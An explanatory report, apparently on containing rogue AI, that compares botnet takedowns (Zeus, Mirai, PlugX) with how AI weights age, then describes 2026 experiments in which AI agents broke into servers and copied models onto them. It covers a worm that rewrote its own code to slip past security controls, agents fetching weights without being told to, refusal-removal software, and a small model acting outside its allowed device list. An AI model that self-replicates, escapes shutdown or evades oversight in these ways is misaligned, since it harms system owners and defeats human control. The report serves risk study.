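Cleaning a machine removes an infection but does not stop the machine from catching the same malware again. Arresting an operator stops one person from giving orders, but the infected machines may keep spreading the malware, and another criminal may take them over. Only deleting every copy of the program and its source code would prevent successors built from the same code, and nobody has managed this for Zeus, Mirai or PlugX.

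### Zeus

Zeus steals money from online bank accounts. Its author, Evgeniy Bogachev, sold it to other criminals as a kit, which first appeared in 2005. In October 2010 the FBI arrested more than 90 people in the United States over an attempt to steal more than $70 million with it, according to the security company Radware. Some of Bogachev's customers were among those arrested, but he remained free and the code still existed.

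In May 2011 the complete source code of one version of Zeus leaked to underground forums. Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) predicted that malware writers would modify the code and make the threat more widespread, and they soon did. Ice IX, one of the first kits based on the leaked code, was meant to fix weaknesses in Zeus and be harder to detect. ThreatDown's *The life and death of the ZeuS Trojan* lists six later variants: Citadel, GameOver, Panda Banker, Terdot, Floki and Sphinx. Police and companies took action against several of them, with mixed results.

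**Citadel.** In June 2013 Microsoft and the FBI cut off more than 1,400 botnets that ran on Citadel. A US court later sent one of Citadel's developers to prison for five years. But Softpedia reported that one criminal group had escaped both this operation and the 2014 action against GameOver.

The GameOver botnet had infected at least half a million computers, which passed commands to one another instead of relying on a single server. Police and private companies took control of it on 30 May 2014, according to Shadowserver (2014), a non-profit that helped to identify the victims. A little over a month later, an altered version appeared. Researchers counted only a small fraction of the earlier number of infections that summer, so the operation helped even though it didn't end the malware.

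Criminals developed the **Terdot** malware family into one better known as Zloader. Microsoft seized Zloader's internet domains in April 2022, and the malware largely disappeared. Analysts then found a new version that had been in development since about September 2023.

Deleting every leaked copy of Zeus in 2011 would not have prevented GameOver, because its author, Bogachev, had his own. He had announced his retirement but kept working on the malware for a smaller group. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) lists private versions of Zeus from September 2010 onwards, before the source code became public.

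Arrests were slow. US prosecutors charged Bogachev in 2014, according to Fox-IT's *The Background of GameOver ZeuS* (2015), and the FBI offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest. Another alleged developer, whose group had used a private version of Zeus, was taken into US custody only in 2025, 13 years after his indictment, according to *Tag Archives* on KrebsOnSecurity, Brian Krebs's cybercrime news site.

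### Mirai

Mirai infects routers, cameras and other small internet-connected devices. Its operators use them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it stops working. One of its creators published the source code on a hackers' forum on 30 September 2016. Three weeks later, somebody else used a variant against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people in the United States could not reach Twitter or Netflix for several hours.

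Mirai and its early variants infected about 600,000 devices at their peak that November. The three Americans who wrote Mirai pleaded guilty in December 2017, when their code had been public for over a year. A court sentenced them to probation after they helped the FBI with other cases. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* cites an analysis that found 116 branches among more than 21,000 samples. One of these branches, Satori, infected more than 260,000 routers.

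The attacks have also grown. Mirai hit Krebs's website with about 0.6 terabits per second in September 2016. In late 2025, according to TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected*, a botnet called Aisuru reached 31.4 terabits per second, roughly fifty times as much. Home internet connections had become much faster, so each infected device could send more traffic.

### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

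On 19 March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The Hacker News (2026) reported that court documents described all four as Mirai variants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* says that the American part of the operation targeted command servers, while the Canadian and German parts targeted the botnets' operators. The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

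| Botnet | Estimated devices | Attack commands alleged by March 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisuru | 1–4 million (autumn 2025) | More than 200,000 | Appeared in late 2024 |
| Kimwolf | More than 2 million (January 2026) | More than 25,000 | Grew out of Aisuru in October 2025 |
| JackSkid | – | At least 90,000 | Reached devices on home networks, as Kimwolf did |
| Mossad | – | About 1,000 | – |
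| Dysphoria | About 296,000 (August 2026) | – | Developed through variants of JackSkid |

The Aisuru estimate comes from Cloudflare (2025), a company that shields websites from attacks. The estimate spans a wide range because infected devices are hard to count from outside. The Kimwolf figure comes from KrebsOnSecurity.

The Dysphoria botnet is the best evidence of what happened after the operation. The security laboratory XLab and China's national cybersecurity response team trace its development through variants of JackSkid, one of the four botnets that the authorities had just disrupted. *Botnet Rising Star* reports that XLab had been tracking it since the first quarter of 2026, so some of this development may have preceded the operation. By 13 August, Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2026) was warning network owners about roughly 296,000 devices that Dysphoria had taken over, about a tenth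 of the four botnets' combined total. Its developers have also changed how infected devices find their command servers, which makes the botnet harder to take down.

Attack statistics are less clear. In its report on the first half of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 attacks of more than one terabit per second on the networks it protects, 130 in the first quarter and 805 in the second. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare (2026) thinks may reflect the action against the four botnets.

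The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. The largest attacks became six times as common immediately after the operation, and in the third quarter there were still nearly twice as many as before it. Attackers had also shifted in the spring towards methods that rely less on a large botnet, and then almost completely abandoned one of them. These changes may explain both the rise and the fall better than the police operation does. Mirai was still active in August, five months after the operation, when Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as coming from Mirai-type botnets.

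Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported. If the charges are correct, the arrest removed an operator, but rival botnets had already copied Kimwolf's methods. That summer researchers found another new variant, Evooo1Bot, which added several capabilities to the ten-year-old Mirai code, according to The Record's *New Mirai variant adds stealth capabilities to notorious botnet code*.

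### PlugX

PlugX lets an operator control somebody else's Windows computer and copy files from it. Hackers linked to China have used versions of it since at least 2008. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda released a version that was a worm, copying itself onto USB sticks and from there onto other computers. The worm was probably meant to steal data from networks with no internet connection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* says the Chinese government paid the group to develop the version that the FBI later removed.

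In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos describes a variant that first drew attention in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and appeared the following January in Ghana, 10,000 miles away. The French security company Sekoia thinks the operators abandoned their command server because they could no longer manage so many infected machines. The worm could still spread without the server when people carried infected USB sticks from one computer to another.

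In September 2023 Sekoia acquired the abandoned server's internet address for $7. Over the next six months, computers at about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it, and 90,000 to 100,000 addresses still did so each day. SecurityWeek's *Self Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* explains that the number of computers may differ, because several office computers may share one address and a provider may give one home computer a new address every few days.

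Sekoia also estimated that the worm was infecting 20,000 machines a day. That is hard to reconcile with a stable daily total of about 100,000, since just as many machines would have to drop out each day and the average infection would last only about five days. Many of the apparent new infections were probably old ones whose address had changed. The worm was still active more than three years after its release, but we can't tell from these figures whether its R was above or below 1.

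#### The disinfection

Computers infected with PlugX kept contacting the server for commands, so whoever held its address could send one that made the malware delete itself. Sekoia was reluctant to alter strangers' computers without legal authority, so it offered the method to governments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data about infected networks, 22 expressed interest in disinfection and ten carried it out.

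The French authorities, who led the campaign, began on 18 July 2024. By the end of the year, the participating countries had sent 59,475 disinfection messages to 5,539 addresses (The Hacker News, 2024). That number of addresses is only about 6% of the number that contacted the server on a typical day. Sekoia was not surprised by the low figure, because the most heavily infected countries had not asked for help and some participants had limited the work to particular networks.

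Under US law, the FBI needed a court's permission to delete PlugX from infected computers. Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, it used nine successive warrants to delete the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, sworn by an FBI agent, says that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. It also reports a "consistent rate of disinfection" in December 2024, with numerous computers still infected. The rate should have been falling if the FBI had been close to finishing.

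Neither operation could remove the malware from unplugged USB sticks or computers on isolated networks, because the deletion message had to reach a running copy on a computer connected to the internet. Sekoia had also written a program that could clean a stick, but only if it was plugged into an infected computer when the message arrived. This method changed files on the stick, and the campaign mostly used a simpler one that left even plugged-in sticks infected.

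A cleaned computer could be infected again if someone plugged in an infected USB stick and opened the malware's disguised shortcut. An infected stick is therefore much like a dormant copy of an AI, and nobody knows how many remain. In their conference talk *Unplugging PlugX*, Sekoia's researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024) said the worm's way of spreading made it "nearly unstoppable". They also warned that a "dead botnet might not be truly dead", since anyone who gained control of the old server's address could have used the infected machines again. This is a case of suppression, because somebody has to keep criminals from controlling that address for as long as the sticks last.

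The operators were also still active. Recorded Future's *Chinese State-Sponsored RedDelta Targeted Taiwan, Mongolia, and Southeast Asia* (2025) found that a group overlapping with Mustang Panda used a customised version of PlugX until December 2024, while the clean-up was under way. In August 2025, IBM's researchers discovered a new USB worm that they attributed to Mustang Panda. Mühr and Chung report in *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* that the worm runs only on devices with IP addresses in Thailand, which should keep it from spreading around the world as its predecessor did.

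### What limited the descendants

Publishing a security flaw can slow a botnet even while the botnet's code remains in circulation. On 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient disclosed the weakness that had let Kimwolf spread so fast, and Kimwolf's growth slowed somewhat. But patches help only if owners install them, and few people think about updating a router. Evooo1Bot spreads through unpatched flaws in equipment from at least six manufacturers.

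Removing malware may do little good if the flaw that let it in remains. The original Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. But unless the owner also changed the factory password, Mirai could reinfect the device within minutes.

Botnets also limit one another, because they compete for the same devices and often shut rivals out. Suppose three botnets hold a million devices each, and together these are all the vulnerable devices. If police clean one botnet's devices but don't fix the flaw, the other two can infect them, and the total may soon be back at three million. Patching or replacing those devices would reduce the total for good. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* describes a new Mirai-based variant that was already competing for devices at about the time of the March operation. FastNetMon sells protection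 against botnet attacks, but KrebsOnSecurity also reported that several botnets were copying Kimwolf's methods and competing for the same devices.

Running a botnet also takes skill and money, although less than it used to. Some criminals rented out Zeus botnets after the leak, which saved their customers the initial cost and the maintenance. The operators of Kimwolf and JackSkid allegedly sold access to infected devices in a similar way. In 2026 an operation across 21 countries targeted more than 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services but led to only four arrests. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* that these services have continued to spread. Building a large botnet doesn't seem to require years of experience either, since sources told KrebsOnSecurity that one of the two main suspects in the Kimwolf case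 was 15.

### Source code and weights

Mirai's descendants multiplied partly because anyone with programming skill could edit the source code. A programmer can read source code, find the part that does a particular job and change only that part. But nobody could read through a model's weights and find the ones to change to make the model, for example, copy itself more cautiously.

People can change weights by training instead, which requires examples of the desired behaviour. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so training a 27-billion-parameter model on ten million fragments would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A data-centre GPU that managed 400 trillion a second would need a little over an hour, at a rental cost of a few dollars. In practice the job might need a second GPU for memory, even if it trained only an adapter, and collecting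 good examples and testing the result would cost more. Still, the expense would deter few people. Some changes need even less expertise. Heretic, for example, is ready-made software for removing refusals.

A leaked model would probably have many modified descendants, as Zeus and Mirai did. But retraining is less precise than editing source code, and a change to one behaviour may affect others, so more of the model's descendants might be worse than the original at surviving. The scaffold around the model is ordinary source code, which a programmer could edit as easily as Mirai's.

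Size is a more important difference. Mirai is well under a megabyte and runs on a cheap camera, whereas the 27-billion-parameter model takes up at least 13.5 gigabytes and needs far more powerful hardware. Millions of badly secured cameras and routers would therefore be of little use for running it. The machines that could run it are fewer and more expensive, and their owners are more likely to notice someone else using them.

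A botnet without an operator can't do much. PlugX went on spreading after Mustang Panda abandoned the server, but nobody was telling the infected machines what to steal. A rogue AI could make such decisions itself, so there might be no operator to arrest. Police could still arrest a person who restarted it, but that would not stop the copies already running.

The PlugX clean-up also depended on the malware staying the same. Every infected computer kept contacting one fixed address and carried out commands from whoever controlled it. The FBI asked the court to keep its warrants sealed because it feared that publicity would lead the hackers to change the malware before the clean-up was finished. A capable rogue AI might notice that its copies were disappearing and make such changes itself.

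## How fast old model weights become obsolete

Like the PlugX worm, a stored AI model does not change with age, but this may be a bigger disadvantage for the model. If someone restarts a 2026 model in 2036, owners will have patched many of its old targets, and defenders will have had ten more years of AI progress. By this argument, dormant copies lose their danger with age, so the world could simply wait.

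The evidence that people soon stop using old models is good. The evidence that old models become harmless is much weaker.

### What ages and what does not

A copy of a model will produce the same output in 2036 as it does today if the software and settings are the same, but it will also have the same limits. Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, contains no information about software written since then and can handle only 2,048 tokens (fragments of text) at a time. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of different models. By late 2025, the average OpenRouter request contained over 6,000 tokens, and programming requests routinely contained more than 20,000, about ten times LLaMA's limit.

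An old model can still do a task if the task hasn't become harder. Copying a file to another server is about as difficult as it was in 2023, so a model that can do it now will probably be able to do it in 2036. But a model that can break into a well-run company's network today may fail once the company has better defences.

Old files can also stop working with new programs. In August 2023 llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, adopted a new file format and dropped the old one. This was only a nuisance, because users could convert their files or keep an old version of the program. Earlier that summer, the programmer Andrej Karpathy published about 700 lines of code that could run Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, without any other AI software. Trišović (2026) notes in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* that existing tools let researchers run archived open weights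 indefinitely.

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, can disappear from use. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) looked at 20,575 scientific papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 34% of those papers relied on at least one model that its provider had shut down.

### How long people keep using a model

Trišović tracked 62 language models through about 108,500 papers that cite them, counting only the papers that used a model to produce their results. A model's use typically rises, peaks and then falls. The peak came 4.0 years after release for models released in 2019, 2.0 years for those from 2022, and 1.5 years for those from 2023, although the last group had only three years of data.

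Newer models also stayed above half their peak use for less time, with the period shrinking by about 23% per release year. At that rate, a model from 2023 would stay above half its peak for less than half as long as one from 2020. The year of release mattered far more than the model's size or whether its weights were open.

Model use shifts even faster on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Meta's share of open-model use there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Their data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so "zero" means that no Meta model was in the top ten. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek accounted for over half of open-model use early in 2025, but by the end of the year no single model had more than about a quarter.

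These figures probably exaggerate how completely people abandon old models. OpenRouter customers can switch models very easily, and its data don't include models that people run on their own hardware. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that some DeepSeek users left for other models and came back a few months later.

People also still modify old models. Llama's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. But Meta had released few models in the previous year, so much of that 11% must have been based on older ones.

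Download counts are a poor guide to both current use and the number of surviving copies. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had 31 million downloads by May 2026, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that outdated automatic software keeps downloading models from before 2023 without doing anything useful with them. For example, tests for the program vLLM routinely download OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses.

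### Smaller successors

The LLaMA generation was behind from the start. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, setting the best result of the period on each benchmark at 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 39.9. Open models first overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, when Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

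Much smaller models soon outperformed Llama 2. In April 2024, nine months after releasing Llama 2, Meta released a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters. In Meta's own tests, this model solved 62% of a set of short programming problems, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved 26%. At two bytes per parameter, the Llama 3 model takes up 16 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the Llama 2 model.

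The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card matched the best AI systems from no more than a year earlier (*Open-weight models*). A timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists 18 important open-weight releases, from LLaMA in February 2023 to the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August 2026. That is an average of one every two and a half months.

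An old rogue AI would have to compete with newer systems for hardware. A criminal who broke into a computer with one good GPU would get much more out of it by running a recent model than by running LLaMA. This is probably the strongest reason to expect few restarts of old models, but it doesn't apply to a rogue AI based on a new one.

### The lag behind closed models

Defenders can use the best closed models, while anyone who restarts a stored model will usually have to use an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long open models took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimated that the average lag was four months between January and May 2026.

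Results for hacking are similar or slightly worse. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's combined measure of hacking ability, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two slightly older open models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

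Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open models are. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private tests. One likely explanation is that developers have trained their models on the public questions or very similar ones.

Open models' lag behind closed ones may also disappear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Trends this short often don't continue, but defenders should not count on keeping even a few months' lead over the newest open models.

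These figures are for the latest open models. A dormant copy would be further behind, by however long it had spent on the disk. If somebody restarted GLM-5.3 in August 2029, and the lag had stayed the same, it would be about three and a half years behind the best closed models at hacking, which is how old LLaMA was when GLM-5.3 came out.

### New training and tools for old weights

LLaMA also shows how much people can improve a model after its release. The original version simply continued the text it was given and followed instructions poorly. Less than three weeks after Meta announced it, Stanford researchers had spent under $600 to train the smallest version to follow instructions. That June, researchers at Meta extended the text it could handle from 2,048 tokens to 32,768 with at most 1,000 more training steps. A dormant copy of the original file would not have changed, but anyone who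 restarted it could have applied both improvements.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews many techniques for improving a trained model, including better prompts, web browsers and other tools, and scaffolds that split a task into steps. It compares them by *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which developers would have had to increase the computation used in the original training to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than five, and some more than twenty. When a technique required further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original.

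These gains are large, but new models have improved faster. In the early 2020s, developers increased the computation in their largest training runs roughly fourfold each year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, that is about a twelvefold improvement per year. At that pace, a fivefold gain makes up for about eight months of progress (ln 5 / ln 12 = 0.65 years), and a twentyfold gain for about fourteen months. Someone could combine several techniques, but the gains might overlap, and most of the techniques would improve newer models too.

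More recent evidence suggests that further training can still improve a model a lot. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 two months later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning training after the main run. GLM-5.3 became the best open model at hacking on Epoch AI's measure. But Z.ai had a large budget and expert staff, which a person with old weights on a laptop would not have.

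An old model may also be unable to use a new scaffold. Modern scaffolds require a model that can call tools in an exact format and keep track of a long task. If the model makes a mistake at every third step, more tools will not help much. Developers also have little reason to adapt their scaffolds for models that few people use. An AI that could write its own scaffold would depend less on those developers, so models from 2026 may stay useful longer than LLaMA has.

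LLaMA is a rather poor test of whether old models become less dangerous, because there is no evidence that it could ever have sustained itself as a rogue AI. A model that had once managed to spread would start out much more capable, and it might remain dangerous for years after better models had replaced it.

### Targets that stay vulnerable

An old model does not have to match the best defenders if it can find badly defended targets. In November 2008 the Conficker worm began spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Its operators later abandoned it, but researchers at Delft University of Technology still counted nearly a million infected machines six years after security companies had cut off the operators' access. Similar neglect lets malware descended from Mirai keep infecting cameras and routers. Those devices can't run a large model, but a rogue AI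 running elsewhere could use them to hide its traffic or to reach better computers on the same network.

Defenders' fixes can also help attackers. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, the change often appears in the public code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the change and work out what the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this with the Firefox web browser. It turned published fixes for six releases into working attacks that each required only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. An old model with this ability would keep learning about new flaws from published fixes, and it could exploit those flaws against anyone slow to update.

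Cheap models can also make up for some of their weakness by trying more often. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier, on hacking tasks that both could solve reliably. Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. If an old model cost as little as DeepSeek but succeeded only once in ten attempts, each success would cost $2.80 on average, less than a quarter of the price of using Opus. This works only if failed attempts don't make later ones less likely to succeed. A company that noticed the first nine attempts could block the tenth, but AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

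Other harms do not require breaking into a computer. A fraudulent message has to persuade a person, and people cannot be patched as software can. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, about half of open-model use on OpenRouter in mid-2025 was role-play, such as storytelling and conversations with invented characters. Many users evidently found these models good enough at playing a character, which is much the same skill a romance scam requires. Banks may get better at blocking suspicious payments, and people may become warier of strangers online. But an old model would not need to outperform the best AI to find victims.

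Cheaper hardware will make old models easier to run. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes, so holding them in GPU memory requires at least seven 80-gigabyte GPUs. Few people own that much hardware. If its price halved every three years, it would cost about a tenth as much after ten years. Many more people could then restart today's largest models, although most of those people could also run something newer and better on the same machines.

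### When an old copy would stop spreading

Some of the changes described above lower a restarted copy's R, and others raise it. Whether R stays above 1 depends partly on how the copy gets its computing power.

Suppose a rogue AI spreads by breaking into computers and has an R of 4 when it first appears. If R falls in proportion to the number of computers it can still break into, it drops below 1 once owners have secured more than three-quarters of them. But if 30% of the computers never receive updates, R never falls below 1.2. The real R could be higher, because the program can keep trying other computers after a failed attempt.

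A rogue AI might instead rent computers with money from fraud. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a copy rents a GPU for $1,440 a month, earns $2,000 a month and lasts three months before somebody shuts it down. It has $560 to spare each month, or $1,680 over the three months. If it needs to pay only the first month's rent for each new copy, R is 1,680 / 1,440, or about 1.2. If competition from newer systems cuts its income to $1,700 a month, R falls to about 0.5. If the rent then halves, R rises to about 4. Cheaper computing would also help rival fraudsters, which might reduce the copy's income again. Still, a fairly small change in income or rent could decide whether the old copy spreads.

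| What matters | R probably falls below 1 if | R may stay above 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's computers | Owners secure most of the machines it can use, and defenders notice its failed attempts | Enough suitable machines never receive updates |
| Money to rent computers | Newer systems take most of its income | Rents fall faster than its income |
| Improvements | Nobody updates its scaffold or trains it further | Somebody does, or the AI can do this itself |

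No one seems to have published a measurement of how an AI's R changes with age. Existing tests compare open models with other models rather than testing them against a later year's defences. Researchers could get part of the answer by testing the same weights every year on a simulated network with up-to-date software and active defenders. Running each test with both the original scaffold and the best current one would show how much of the model's ability to spread had faded and how much new tools had restored.

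## Experiments in which downloadable models copied themselves

In 2026 three groups of researchers tested whether current AI models could spread from machine to machine. In each study, an AI agent got copies of an ordinary open-weight model running on other machines without human help after the start. The researchers had made the machines easy to break into and had told the agents to spread.

### Breaking in, copying and starting up

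*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments at Palisade Research. The researchers told a model to break into a second server and install a working AI agent there, including the weights, the software that runs them, the scaffold and the prompt. They had planted one flaw in a website on that server. The flaw was fairly easy to exploit, and anyone who did so could find login details for the server itself. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

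The open-weight models, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, ran on the first server and copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers and cannot reach their own weights, so the researchers had them install the largest of the Qwen models instead, which takes up about 119 gigabytes. The last number in each Qwen name below is the model's parameter count in billions.

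| Model | Weights to copy | Runs refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
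| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considered this increase the new part of the study.

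Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4 only in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and got a working model in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs, transferred the weights in all 35 and got a working model in 29. Opus 4 mostly failed at moving a very large file and setting up the software to run it. Because it could already hack this particular server, the results are little evidence of how much better Opus 4.6 would be at breaking into a well-defended company.

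The copies could also make further copies. The researchers rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It broke into the second server and started a copy of itself there, which did the same to the third. The website on each server had a different kind of flaw. The chain reached the fourth server in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. They had set up each server so that the prompt led to the next one, so no copy had to search the internet for a target.

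In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first server, although nobody had suggested this. A spreading AI can therefore get its weights from a model hub without any person choosing to download them. Taking the model off the hub would block that route, but the agent could still copy the weights from the machine it was already using.

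### A worm in a closed network

In the Palisade chain, each copy attacked one prepared target. In a real outbreak, each copy could attack many machines, some of which would be unable to run the model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real outbreak in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers), each with at least one planted weakness, to represent the servers, office computers and small connected devices of an invented company. In each of 15 trials, they released an AI-driven worm on the network and left it alone for seven days.

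The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 with unchanged weights. The paper does not name the model, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The worm installed its agent program on each machine it captured, but installed the model only on machines with a suitable GPU. Agents on other machines sent prompts to a GPU machine and acted on the responses. At the start, the responses came from GPU machines outside the company network, which stood in for machines captured earlier.

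On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of the 33, or 62%. The longest line of descent had seven generations. A meaningful R can't be calculated from these figures because nobody was removing copies and the worm was running out of new machines to infect.

Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws was enough to stop them. The Toronto worm worked out a separate attack for each machine. It used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. So a model can exploit flaws disclosed after its training if owners are slow to install the fixes.

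The agent also sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a machine's security controls, although nobody had told it to improve itself. A single delete command, like the one investigators used against PlugX, might not work on a program that edits itself.

Much of the worm's ability came from its scaffold. Models this small had done badly in earlier tests, which Guan and colleagues attribute mainly to missing technical knowledge. Their scaffold looked up the knowledge each task required, split the attack into stages and made the model drop approaches that had failed. The team has withheld the scaffold and plans to share it only with vetted researchers, so someone who downloaded the same model would have to build their own.

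### Smaller models on cheaper devices

The Palisade and Toronto systems both needed at least one data-centre GPU, which few machines on the internet have. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a 12 October report by two Anthropic researchers, examines whether an AI could spread through much cheaper hardware. None of its experiments shows a small model copying itself from start to finish, but several show parts of the process.

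The researchers first tested whether cheap devices can run a useful model. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, across them. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-word answer would take about half an hour. The researchers had installed the model themselves, and it did not try to spread.

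*Claude团队又搞事*, an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, reports the researchers' estimate for a botnet the size of Kimwolf. Its two million devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies, but their combined output would only equal that of about 40 data-centre GPUs. Badly secured devices can therefore run a model of this size, though their memory would suggest otherwise, but they are a very poor substitute for data-centre hardware.

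Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could set up another model on unfamiliar equipment. Qwen3.5-9B got Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model, running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In a test over six generations, the first generation succeeded 45% of the time. Later generations inherited notes on earlier failures and succeeded 61% to 84% of the time. 量子位 reports that letting the small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice did not help, because the small model could not identify what it needed advice on.

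The spreading test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Each accepted connections without a password, so breaking in was trivial. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step.

量子位 explains that GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on the machines instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 was too large for them and ran on a separate server throughout, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Switching off that server would have ended the outbreak, because the smaller open-weight models in the study could not carry out the whole sequence of steps. Working copies of Llama would have remained on the machines with nothing to direct them.

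Zhou and Freeman expect this to change soon. They roughly estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one with 30 billion parameters or fewer should match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and a small model that spreads its own weights "may be possible soon after". They also expect such an AI to spread slowly, with its copies doubling every few days. This is consistent with the speed of the TV boxes. At 0.39 tokens per second, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to set up a new copy would take about three days, plus the time it spends reading.

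Even smaller models run faster, but they make more mistakes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, where it wrote about 13 tokens per second. Saxton gave the model a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for any others, but when asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, it issued a command to switch the light on. A model that makes such mistakes is unlikely to get through the dozens of steps involved in installing a copy.

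### What the sceptics say

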